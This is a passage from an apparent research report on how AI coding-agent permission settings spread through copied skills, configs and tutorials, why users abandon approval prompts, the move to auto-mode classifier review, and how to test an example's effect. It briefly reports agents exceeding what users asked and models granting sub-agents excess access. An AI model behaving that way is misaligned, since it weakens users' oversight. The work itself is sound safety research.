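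This left 2,462 reused skills for software engineering. Developers had adopted 1,841 of them, about three quarters, almost word for word (a score above 0.99). The true share is probably lower, because the method misses skills that people renamed or rewrote heavily. Copying the whole file is the easiest way to reuse a skill, since developers can add one from the registry with a single command, so a reused skill is more like a ready-made template than a line of code that someone chose to paste.

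Developers later changed 47.4% of the reused skills, compared with 60.8% of the skills that had no match in the registry. Of the 1,295 reused skills that nobody changed, 40.2% missed at least one update to the registry version. Of the 689 edited copies whose originals had also changed, 429 didn't match the updated original. An author who narrows a skill's permissions in the registry therefore can't assume that the permissions in existing copies will be narrowed too.

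These figures describe whole skills, and most skills contain no permissions. The `allowed-tools` field appears in 15.0% of the registry's skills and 12.5% of those in projects. If reused skills are typical, about 300 to 370 of the 2,462 have the field. The similarity score also excludes this field, because Gao and colleagues compared the body of each skill and `allowed-tools` is in the header. Someone could delete or widen the field and the copy would still count as nearly verbatim.

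Gao and colleagues also sorted a sample of the changes by type. Of 188 skills that developers had altered on adoption, 24 (12.8%) had changes to "environment setup and permissions". Developers altered only a quarter of reused skills on adoption, which suggests that about 3% of all reused skills had such changes. The category was about as common among 256 locally written skills that developers had edited later (10.2%). It combines permissions with installation steps, and the changes they describe mostly concern installation, so edits to permissions may have been rarer still. But they may have classed some edits to `allowed-tools` as changes to the header. One developer removed a skill's entire Claude-specific header to fit a format for any agent, which would also delete any tool approvals in the header, whether or not the developer thought about them.

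Skills can also tell the agent in plain language to ask before it acts, such as before deleting a branch of the code. In a sample of 180 skills, 63% had instructions about dealing with the user. Developers rarely changed these instructions, doing so in only 1.6% of the skills they altered on adoption and 1.2% of the skills they edited later. The skill author's decisions about when the agent should ask mostly stayed in place, although the model may not always follow such instructions.

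### Files that nobody edits

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 10,008 public repositories containing 6,145 agent configuration files. Most of the files were for Claude Code, and some were for GitHub Copilot and Cursor, an AI code editor. Of all the configuration files, 58.45% had exactly one commit, meaning a developer added the file and never committed a change to it.

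Inertia could explain this, but users may also have been satisfied with the file or stopped working on the project. The files also had a median age of four months, so many were too new to need revision. Madatha tried to allow for age by dividing each file's commits by its age in months. The median was 0.4 commits a month for agent files and 0.6 for GitHub Actions workflows, which automate jobs such as testing. But the count includes the commit that created the file, which raises the rate most for young files. The workflows were older, with a median age of 17 months, so the real gap in editing is probably wider than the gap between these rates.

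Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found a different pattern in active projects. The study covered 22,854 repositories that had at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks) and changes within the previous 90 days. About a quarter had instruction files for coding agents in their main folder, and developers had edited 81.8% of these files after creating them. Abandoned projects may therefore account for part of Madatha's figure. The two studies also counted different files, since Madatha included everything above a minimum size in a project's Claude Code folder, while Zarzycki looked only at the main instructions.

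A file can keep its original lines even when developers edit it often. Claude Code's `/init` command writes a first draft of a project's instructions, with a standard opening line. Zarzycki found text typical of this and similar generators in 15.8% of the projects' instructions, and developers had edited 82.4% of those instructions. Zarzycki identified them by the generator's text that remained, so the figures don't measure how often people delete such text. But a count of edits can miss a particular line that stays unchanged, and a permission is usually only a line or two.

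File histories don't record which settings users want, so researchers can't use them to tell whether users keep a setting because they are satisfied with it or because of inertia. In the Afghan savings experiment, Roshan found out what employees wanted by making every one of them choose again at the end.

Madatha's figure for copying is even harder to apply to agents. After allowing for forks, which are linked copies of whole repositories, 10.06% of configuration files were exact duplicates of a file in another repository. That percentage covers about 30,581 files, roughly four in five of which were GitHub Actions workflows, so the 3,075 duplicates could include anywhere from none to about half of the agent files. Madatha nevertheless presents the figure as evidence that agent configurations spread by copying.

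*Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of the instructions that developers write for Cursor, has more direct evidence. It found that 28.7% of lines were exact duplicates across repositories. A manual check traced some duplicates to the documentation of software that the project used and others to public collections of templates. Copies of whole files seem less common. In Zarzycki's popular projects, only 1.0% of the instructions were near-duplicates of another owner's, though 3.4% shared a paragraph with those of at least two other owners. A permission pasted from a quickstart would also be a fragment rather than a whole file, but both studies covered plain-language instructions, and developers may treat permissions differently.

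### Permissions in shared files

Copied files can spread permissions only if they contain some, and Madatha found declared permissions in just 31 of the 6,145 agent files (0.5%), compared with 33% of GitHub Actions workflows. The program that searched for permissions was unreliable, and Madatha discarded six of its 37 matches, so the true number could be quite different. But even five times as many would be less than 3% of the files. If the shared files declare no permissions, the built-in default applies unless the user has a private setting.

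One reason for the low number is that many agent files consist of plain-language instructions. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) collected `CLAUDE.md`, the main instruction file for Claude Code, from 481 repositories. The model reads and interprets the instructions in this file, but Claude Code doesn't enforce them. Yan estimated that only 4% to 16% of the security rules in these files had a matching built-in control, depending on how close the match had to be. For example, a developer could replace "never run `npm publish`" with a deny rule, but no built-in setting can recognise customer secrets in a log. Some developers therefore state what an agent may do in instructions that a search for permissions won't find.

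Public projects also leave out many permissions that users grant. For instance, a shared repository need not include Claude Code users' private settings files. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that some developers publish their agent settings in separate repositories for personal configuration, so a search of project repositories could miss them. Vendors such as Anthropic have usage data that can show some of these missing permissions.

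In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,660 projects with more elaborate configurations. These "setups" were repositories with at least two kinds of agent component, such as skills, MCP servers or settings. They looked for two kinds of broad grant. The first was a rule in a settings file that allowed any shell command, or any use of a program that can run other code. For example, `Bash(python:*)` lets the agent run any Python program. The second was an equally broad entry in a skill's `allowed-tools` field.

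| Broad grant | Setups | Share of all setups | Share of setups with that kind of component |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a settings file | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| In a skill | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| Either | 165 | 6.2% | not reported |

The last column better shows how often people write a broad grant when their setup has a place for one. For settings, it covers the 533 setups with settings or hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points in the agent's work. Some of these setups have no list of allow rules, so the share among those with a list is probably higher than 12.6%.

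Counting broad grants requires knowing how the framework interprets each rule. Kapner and colleagues initially counted as broad any rule that approves every use of `find`, a search program that can also delete files and run other programs. They removed 62 findings after learning from Anthropic's documentation that Claude Code doesn't apply such rules to those two uses. A second program they had written to check the count had made the same mistake. Their definition of a broad grant also excludes at least some grants for git, so the sample value in the Agent Skills specification, which approves every git command, might not count as broad. A skill that copied it might therefore not appear in the table.

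The results reveal little about where the broad grants came from. Before counting, Kapner and colleagues removed 65 repositories as duplicates or derived copies, which might have been good evidence of copying. They also excluded some findings because they were in templates, but no repository with a broad grant was dropped for that reason. Of 511 collections of skills for others to use, 3.7% contained broad tool approvals, almost the same share as in the setups. We might expect similar shares if people copied skills with their permissions intact, but the similarity could easily be a coincidence. Kapner and colleagues point out that showing that permissions moved from one group to the other would require matching the skills' content or tracing their installation.

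*A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) contains the full text of 18,167 configuration files. A researcher could check for copying more closely by searching these files for the exact permission values in vendors' documentation, but nobody appears to have published such a search.

### "Never" in other people's tutorials

OpenAI's MCP quickstart skips approvals by setting `require_approval` to `"never"`, and many tutorials by other organisations do the same. One is *Using MCP resources with the Responses API*, a lesson from a Hyperskill programming course, where the example connects a model to Dropbox and asks it to summarise an earnings report. Files in Dropbox are often private, so OpenAI's reason for skipping approvals in the quickstart doesn't apply. Later in the lesson, Hyperskill explains the setting and shows how to require approval or exempt a single tool from it.

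The same value appears in several other places:

- FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP servers, uses it without explanation to connect to a server that rolls dice.
- Trends MCP, a service that supplies data on online trends, uses it because all three of its tools are read-only.
- OwnSona's *Responses API*, a manual page for a server that stores personal memories, uses it in an example that asks "Where does my son live?" The manual says the value suits programs that run with nobody present to approve calls.
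- MCP Analytics, a blog, uses it for a connection to the payment company Stripe that can create payment links.

These authors may have copied the line from OpenAI, but they could also have arrived at it independently. OwnSona and Trends MCP each give a sensible reason for it. The setting's design also leads developers to `"never"`, because approval for every call is already the default, and a developer who adds the line to change that has to write either `"never"` or a longer list of tools. `"never"` also keeps a sample program short, as in OpenAI's quickstart.

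Even where an author copied the line, its source is hard to identify, because it appears in at least two of OpenAI's guides and one tutorial may have copied another. OpenAI's current MCP guide lists Dropbox's tools but has no Dropbox code, so Hyperskill's example must be an adaptation or come from somewhere else, such as an older version of the guide. A shared mistake would be much stronger evidence of copying. For example, a non-existent permission from Android's documentation appeared in five apps.

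Some tutorials don't follow the pattern. Speakeasy's *How to connect OpenAI Responses API to MCP* lists the options side by side, calls `"never"` the fastest and `"always"` the most secure, and notes that approval is the default. Apache ShardingSphere, a database project, advises users to keep approvals for tools that can write data. These pages aren't a representative sample, so they can't show what proportion of tutorials use `"never"`. But a developer who consults several tutorials could easily see `"never"` more than once and take it for a consensus, even if every author just wanted a short example.

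### AI agents as copiers

AI agents now often read the documentation and write the configuration. Zarzycki found that 17.7% of projects' instructions began in a commit marked as AI-assisted, and many tools leave no such mark. If a user asks an agent to connect an MCP server, the agent may look up the vendor's guide and adapt the first example, including its permission.

Models depend heavily on examples when they use unfamiliar software. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) describes an experiment in which models completed code using the documentation for less common Python libraries. The experiment covered 1,017 library functions and similar features, according to a summary in *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026). Removing the code examples and leaving only the written descriptions cut accuracy from 0.66–0.82 to 0.22–0.39.

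The researchers also tested models on 133 functions from one library, using examples that didn't quite fit the task. Models sometimes missed the mismatch and copied the wrong usage. An agent could likewise copy the `"never"` from OpenAI's quickstart into a program where it doesn't fit. More varied examples helped in at least one case, apparently because the model had to work out which usage applied. However, a wrong usage in that experiment produced the wrong output, but a program with an overly broad permission usually works, so an agent that tests its own code wouldn't notice the problem.

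Agents also take examples from the project they are working on. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents added features to versions of existing repositories that differed only in whether the related code was secure. The researchers measured how often the agents' code worked and had no vulnerabilities, and concluded that agents carry existing vulnerabilities into new code. Because only the examples differed, the experiment is better evidence of copying than a match between files. A similar process could spread a broad allow rule from one settings file to another, but the experiment tested ordinary program code.

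Models can also reproduce permissive settings without an example to copy. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that 38.3% of the vulnerabilities found in the AI-written code it studied were information leaks. Most came from printed error details or from debug mode, a setting that helps developers test a web program but can expose its internals to visitors. Sometimes the model added a comment that debug mode should be turned off in production. The models may have learned to turn it on from beginners' tutorials, which often do so, but the researchers didn't trace the origin. The comment is similar to a "for demonstration only" note beside a permission, and people still publish live systems with debug mode on.

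There is some evidence on how well models assign permissions, though not on whether users copy them. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites two tests. In AuthBench, coding agents often left out permissions that a task needed and included others that it didn't. In ClawArena-Team, models that delegated work to other agents tended to grant them more access to the workspace than necessary. Both results show that models can choose permissions badly, but neither shows whether an example led them to do so.

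No published study appears to have tested whether agents copy permission values from documentation when they write configurations. If they do, the user may have even less chance to reconsider the value than someone who pastes it, because it may be in the middle of a long change that the user only skims. But an agent can also read the whole guide in seconds, find the option to exempt only certain tools, and work out which tools are read-only. An agent that did this well would save the user most of the work of choosing a narrower permission and could weaken the example's effect.

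## Why do users abandon cautious permission settings?

If inertia alone decided permissions, most Claude Code users would have gone on approving actions one at a time, because the tool worked that way when they installed it. In Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company described its old default as deliberately conservative, with a prompt before every shell command and every change to a file. Many users loosened it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes these figures, which the company published a week before it replaced that default in August:

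- Users approved 97% of approval prompts.
- As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands.
- 62% of users had turned on bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

This is the best evidence that inertia alone doesn't explain which permissions users grant, although the two figures measure different things. The 62% includes anyone who clicked at least once. The 25% is a share of sessions, so heavy users are counted many times.

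Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for programs that can run other code, such as `Bash(python:*)`. It isn't clear what these are percentages of. If Anthropic means all active users, 48% had a broad grant, which would be nearly everyone who had created a shell rule. If it means only users with a shell rule, about 24% of active users had a broad grant. Anthropic also reports growth of roughly five percentage points every five weeks, but doesn't make clear which share grew.

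In earlier data, experienced users used automatic approval more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. The data cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the following February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been keener on automation from the start, so the difference between the groups doesn't mean that a typical user changed that much.

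### Personal files and shared files

Even the lower estimate of 24% is nearly twice the rate in public repositories, where Kapner and colleagues found broad rules in 12.6% of the setups that had settings or hooks. One likely reason is that people keep such rules in private files, which a search of GitHub would usually miss. A shared settings file affects everyone who trusts the project, and colleagues can read it and object, so a developer who is only tired of their own permission prompts has more reason to use a personal file.

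The populations also differ. Kapner and colleagues counted public projects, while Anthropic counted people, many of whom presumably work on private code. A person may have dozens of projects, and a broad rule in any one of them is enough to include that person in Anthropic's count.

Neither count shows how many of the rules came from preset examples. But if a quarter to a half of users end up with a broad grant, many who copy one from an example might have created it anyway, so the example would have less lasting effect. Some users in Anthropic's figures may have copied examples, however, so these shares are only a rough guide to what users would do without examples.

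### The cost of being asked

Changing a setting takes effort once. Under Claude Code's old default, keeping the setting also took effort, and users had to make that effort at every prompt. Suppose it takes k seconds to answer a prompt and c seconds to change the setting, and the change would remove n prompts. Changing it saves time if:

n × k > c

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people took about 8 seconds per decision when every action needed approval. At that speed, an allow rule that takes two minutes to write saves time once it has replaced more than 15 prompts. Anthropic says that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and describes users making dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. At 8 seconds each, a hundred decisions would take more than 13 minutes.

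The agent also stops working while it waits for approval. Anthropic's article *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. A developer who starts a long task and leaves for lunch could return to find that the agent stopped after a minute to ask about a harmless command.

The formula leaves out the harm a broad grant might cause, which could easily outweigh the time saved. But that harm is uncertain and comes later, while the relief from prompts is almost immediate. In the present-bias model, Afghan employees put off changing their savings because the effort came first and the gain later. The same bias pushes a developer facing an approval prompt towards loosening the permission.

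Claude Code's permission prompt makes cautious settings easy to abandon, because clicking "don't ask again" takes no longer than clicking "yes". The button is also a preset, since Claude Code writes the resulting rule and Anthropic has chosen how much it covers. Users who want a narrower rule have to write it themselves.

Claude Code now also offers looser permission modes when it asks for approval. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, when auto mode is available, a prompt for a shell command in Manual mode includes the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". When a user approves a plan, the choices include starting the work in auto mode, or in bypass mode if the session was started with bypass mode enabled. Some users may therefore have abandoned the cautious setting partly because they took these options as recommendations, as well as out of annoyance.

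People may also choose broad permissions because the tools offer few intermediate options. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that Codex's automated review applied to every tool in a session, so a user couldn't turn it on for web searches and keep manual approval for email. They also found that Claude's assistant created an email draft without asking, although it was set to "Needs approval".

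### When people override a default

Defaults had a similarly limited effect in a study of office heating. In *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees*, Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013) changed the default temperature in an office building of the OECD, an international economic organisation, during winter and recorded the temperatures employees chose over six weeks. On average, lowering the default by 1°C lowered the chosen setting by 0.38°C, and about 65% of that reduction came from the occupants' behaviour.

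In one of their analyses, Brown and colleagues found that lowering the default thermostat setting by 1°C reduced the temperature people chose more than lowering it by 2°C did. The default also had less effect on people who had often adjusted their thermostats before the experiment. Employees in a cold office feel the default all day, so they have a continual reason to change it. Claude Code's prompts similarly gave developers a continual reason to change their settings. More developers might have kept a default that asked only about risky commands than one that asked about nearly everything.

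The comparison has limits because someone who finds an office too cold can raise the temperature by half a degree, whereas a Claude Code user could remove most prompts with a single choice. People who override a very strict permission setting may therefore end up with much less protection than if they had started with a moderate one. No vendor has published an experiment that tests this by giving users defaults of different strictness.

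*Nudgeable, to a degree* describes a second thermostat experiment, in student housing, where researchers varied the default temperature and how often the thermostat returned to it. The default influenced students in every version, mainly because they had to keep changing the temperature back. Concern for other people's comfort and confusion about the thermostat also contributed. Users of Claude Code, by contrast, had to make an effort each time they stayed with the default. Inertia should favour whichever setting needs less repeated work, even if it isn't the default.

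### Do users still read the prompts?

Users could approve 97% of requests and still be paying attention, since a careful reader would approve 97 out of 100 if those 97 were harmless and useful. Anthropic suspects habit, partly because users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests. But careful users might produce similar figures, because rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes, while rejecting a routine command usually just delays the work.

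Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. An increase in this rate could come from approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after too many prompts. It could also come from better models that make fewer bad requests, or from a change in who uses the tool.

To test attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a staged environment. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew that the researchers were evaluating them, but not that the test concerned approvals.

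Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. The classifier model that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers rejected six commands that the classifier allowed.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline fits approval fatigue, although testers who saw 50 prompts may also have had different tasks or habits. But most testers approved the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue within the session can't be the main reason for the approvals. They may have learned to click through prompts before the experiment, or may not have understood the commands.

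The staged setting could also have made people less careful, because the testers weren't working on their own code, had little to lose, and may have wanted to finish quickly. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the product that did better. So 13.6% is probably a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects, but the large difference is still good evidence that many people approve prompts without checking them properly.

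Developers give a more favourable account of their own behaviour. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Asked how they handle requests, respondents could choose more than one answer:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
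| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time | 22.4% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

People often overestimate how careful they are, and the participants were volunteers from professional networks and online communities. The interviews are more useful for explaining why attention declines. One developer stopped caring because the agent kept asking for similar permissions. Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A third described skipping review almost entirely when work was due in three hours.

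Salerno and colleagues also found that people are selective about what they approve. In their survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 56.1% would never grant an agent full administrative access, but 98.1% were more willing to approve read-only access. A developer could therefore approve nearly every prompt and still intend to stop the dangerous ones. The risk is that a dangerous command looks like the routine ones around it, as one may have in Anthropic's test.

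Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue or a deadline. The same caution applies to the rules in people's settings files. Someone who clicked "don't ask again" on a busy afternoon may never have decided to keep the rule permanently, but it can stay there through inertia.

In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an article from the makers of Cursor, Gomes and McPeak warn that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites evidence from several developers that oversight based on approving each action is under strain.

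### Trust and other ways to supervise

Users may also loosen permissions because the agents have improved. In a conversation published by the programmer Simon Willison, Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said that when the product first came out, she read every prompt extremely carefully and often refused. She said she could delegate more with each new generation of models. Among the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 57% said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor.

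Anthropic's internal data are consistent with this explanation. The company reported that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Wu and her colleagues know the product unusually well, so their trust may be better founded than the average user's.

People who stop approving individual actions may still watch what the agent does. Anthropic found that users with about ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users did so in around 9%. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of logs from real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. They asked for corrections after a turn more often than they interrupted one.

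These interruptions don't necessarily replace approval prompts as a safeguard. In Anthropic's data, users most often interrupted to provide missing technical information or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. An interruption can also come too late, because an agent can delete a folder faster than a person can read the command.

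Users may loosen their permission settings because they trust the agent or because they are tired of prompts, and these reasons call for different responses. A broader permission may suit users who have good reason to trust the agent, while fewer and clearer prompts could restore some of the attention of those who are merely tired. Anthropic's usage figures don't distinguish between the two reasons, and many users probably have both.

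### Rules chosen before the prompts begin

Yan's experiment shows what people choose before they have had to answer any prompts. It involved 113 Americans who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as dealing with email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, for example reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

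| | Approve every action | A model reviews first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People in the last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so few people wanted to grant broad permissions at the start. If developers are similar, many of the broad rules in Claude Code settings probably come from the experience of answering prompts rather than from a preference people already had.

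Choosing "ask" didn't protect participants much. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in the group that chose it, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked. Some participants had also said before the simulation that the assistant should never take certain actions, but when it later asked to take one of them, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

People in this group who set "never" rules saw no prompts for those actions, so those who did see prompts may have been unusually willing to approve. That can't explain the whole difference, because 60% of unrequested actions went ahead across the whole group, compared with 40% among people who had to approve each action. Perhaps people felt that setting a rule had already taken care of the risk, but Yan's data can't show why they approved more.

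After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from approving every action remained statistically significant. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar without them. The simulated day had only 18 actions, fewer than the number of prompts Claude Code users can see in an hour, so it was too short to show whether people would eventually replace "ask" with "allow".

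People who had to approve every action in Yan's experiment still blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. The tasks were very different, but it may have helped that Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including who would receive information and how much money the assistant would spend. A shell command can be hard to interpret even for a programmer. People may ignore some approval prompts because they can't tell what will happen.

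### Automated review becomes the default

Anthropic replaced approval prompts with automated review as the default in Claude Code on August 14, 2026, a date confirmed by *PSA*, a 9to5Mac news report (Hall, 2026). From that day, new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another mode. Some users who had already set a different default were asked once whether to switch, but nothing changed for teams whose administrator had fixed a default for everyone. At first, Enterprise customers and people who used Claude Code through a cloud provider had to turn on auto mode themselves.

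Anthropic has since extended the new default to every plan and provider, except in organisations with a special configuration for health data. In late October, it announced that most of its other Claude apps would adopt it for Pro, Max and Team users.

The change had less effect on the users who had moved furthest from the old default. Those who had selected bypass mode in their personal settings stayed in it unless they accepted the offer to switch. The new default applied to people who had never chosen a starting mode, including those who had been answering prompts one at a time and those who had relied on broad allow rules.

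For the last group, auto mode can also narrow what the agent may do without review. Claude Code sets aside allow rules that would let an agent run arbitrary code, such as `Bash(python:*)`, because commands that matched them would otherwise skip the classifier. It leaves the settings file unchanged, and the rules apply again if the user returns to Manual mode. A broad rule copied from an example may therefore have no effect in auto mode, while a narrow rule still applies. Researchers who count broad rules in users' files need to know which mode those users run.

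Auto mode is safer than approving everything without looking, but not necessarily safer than careful review. In its March evaluation, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. The company acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviewed every action, and it still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

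Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the harm. The result supports the claim that manual approval often failed to prevent harm, but not a precise estimate of how much auto mode reduces it.

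Anthropic hasn't published how many users switched back to Manual mode after August. Some customers Vorwerck interviewed do so for particular tasks. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but returns to manual review when Claude comments on colleagues' work. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, checks each command himself when a session can change live systems. Anthropic chose these customers for an article promoting the feature, so their accounts can't show how common switching back is.

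Even a low rate of switching back would be hard to interpret, because people who never noticed the change would stay in auto mode along with those who like it. Anthropic could separate the two groups, as Roshan did with its savers, by waiting a few months and then asking a random sample of users which mode they want, with none preselected.

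## How can a framework author measure the effect of an example?

Usage data can tell a vendor how many people have a broad grant, but not how many would have one without the example. To find that out, the vendor has to compare people who saw different examples. Reading the vertical bar as "among users who got", the quantity to measure is:

example effect = P(broad grant | broad example) − P(broad grant | narrow example)

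Suppose 30% of new users end up with a broad grant when the quickstart example contains a broad permission, and 25% do when it contains a narrow one. The effect of the example is then 5 percentage points, provided the built-in default is the same for both groups. Both percentages include people who ignored the example, so the framework author doesn't need to estimate separately how many people copied it or what they would have chosen otherwise.

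### What to count, and when

The author first has to define a broad grant precisely enough for a program to recognise it. A grant might count as broad if it lets the agent change data or read private records without asking. Counting every `"never"` as broad would overstate the problem, since that setting is reasonable for the server in OpenAI's MCP quickstart. Some tasks need such a grant, but random assignment should spread those tasks about evenly between the groups.

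The count should also use the permission in force, not just the text of the settings file.

Some users will give up before they have a working agent. If the narrow example is harder to get running, more of the users who see it may give up, and users who give up have no broad grant. The narrow example would then look safer partly because fewer users got an agent working. The author should keep users who give up in the total and report the share with a working agent as a second outcome.

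The day 1 measurement mostly captures copying. By day 30, active users have seen how often the agent stops to ask, and many will have adjusted their settings. The day 90 measurement shows whether the groups have converged, as they largely did in the pension plans.

Even an effect that disappears can leave users exposed for a while. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the example effect is 12 percentage points on day 1, 6 on day 30 and 2 on day 90. If it falls steadily between those dates, it averages 9 points over the first 29 days and 4 over the next 60, or about five extra days of broad access per user on average. The author should choose one of the three dates as the main result in advance, because picking the largest difference afterwards makes it more likely that the result is due to chance.

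### A randomised test

For OpenAI's quickstart, a test could work like this:

1. Write two versions that differ only in the permission. One sets `require_approval` to `"never"`, and the other exempts only the search tool that the example uses. Both must run when pasted.
2. Assign each new account to a version at random when it first opens the page, and show it the same version on every later visit.
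3. Record the permission in force on days 1, 30 and 90.
4. Compare everyone assigned to one version with everyone assigned to the other, whether or not they copied anything.

The last step is called analysis by assignment. Comparing only the people who copied each version could be misleading, because the two groups could contain different kinds of people. A cautious developer might refuse to paste the broad example but paste the narrow one. The people who copied the broad example would then be less cautious on average, and a difference that was already there would look like an effect of the example.

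An author can still estimate the effect on copiers. If 40% of each group copies its example and the overall effect is 5 points, the effect among copiers is 5 ÷ 0.4, or 12.5 points. This assumes that the same kinds of people copy both versions and that the example doesn't influence anyone else. Implied endorsement could make the second assumption false, because a developer may read the example as advice and follow it when writing their own configuration.

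Starter templates are easier to test than documentation because the command that creates a project can pick the version, and everyone who runs it gets the permission set in that version. Documentation is public, so people assigned one version can also see the other in a colleague's copy, a search engine's stored copy or a tutorial. An AI agent may fetch the page without signing in, or write the configuration from memory. This makes the two groups more alike, so a documentation test will tend to underestimate the effect.

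Half the users in this test see an example that the author may already suspect is too broad. That is easier to justify if the broad version is already on the page, because the test then reduces risk for the other half. Writing a broader example just to measure its effect would be much harder to defend.

### How many users the test needs

The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of users in each group:

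n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares with a broad grant that the author expects in the two groups. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the examples made no difference, the test would wrongly report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 30% against 25%:

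n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,247

The author therefore needs about 1,250 users per group, or 2,500 in all. Fischer and colleagues' experiment with search rankings had 218 developers. Split into two equal groups, a sample of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 18 percentage points, so it could easily miss a smaller effect that would still matter for a framework with a million users.

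Smaller effects take far more users to detect. If the author assigns every new account to a version of the example and only half of them open the quickstart, a 5-point effect among readers becomes 2.5 points overall. Detecting 27.5% against 25% takes about 4,850 users per group, nearly four times as many as a 5-point difference would need. Assigning users only when they open the quickstart avoids this dilution.

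Colleagues who share code may copy each other's settings, in which case the author should assign whole organisations to a version. This also raises the number of users, because people in the same organisation tend to have similar settings. The author multiplies n by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of users per organisation and r is the correlation between their settings. With five users each and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 3, and each group needs about 3,750 users.

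### Separating effort from endorsement

If the first test finds an effect, a second, two-by-two test can help explain it. Every user sees the same broad example. Half can apply it with one click, and the other half have to edit a settings file by hand. Within each half, some users see the label "recommended" and others see "demonstration only".

A fifth group makes an active choice. These users see the broad and narrow permissions side by side, in random order and with neither selected, and must pick one before they go on. Suppose the shares with a broad grant on day 30 are as follows (all of these numbers are invented):

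| | "Recommended" | "Demonstration only" |
|---|---|---|
| One click | 40% | 30% |
| Manual editing | 28% | 24% |
| Active choice, no label | 22% | 22% |

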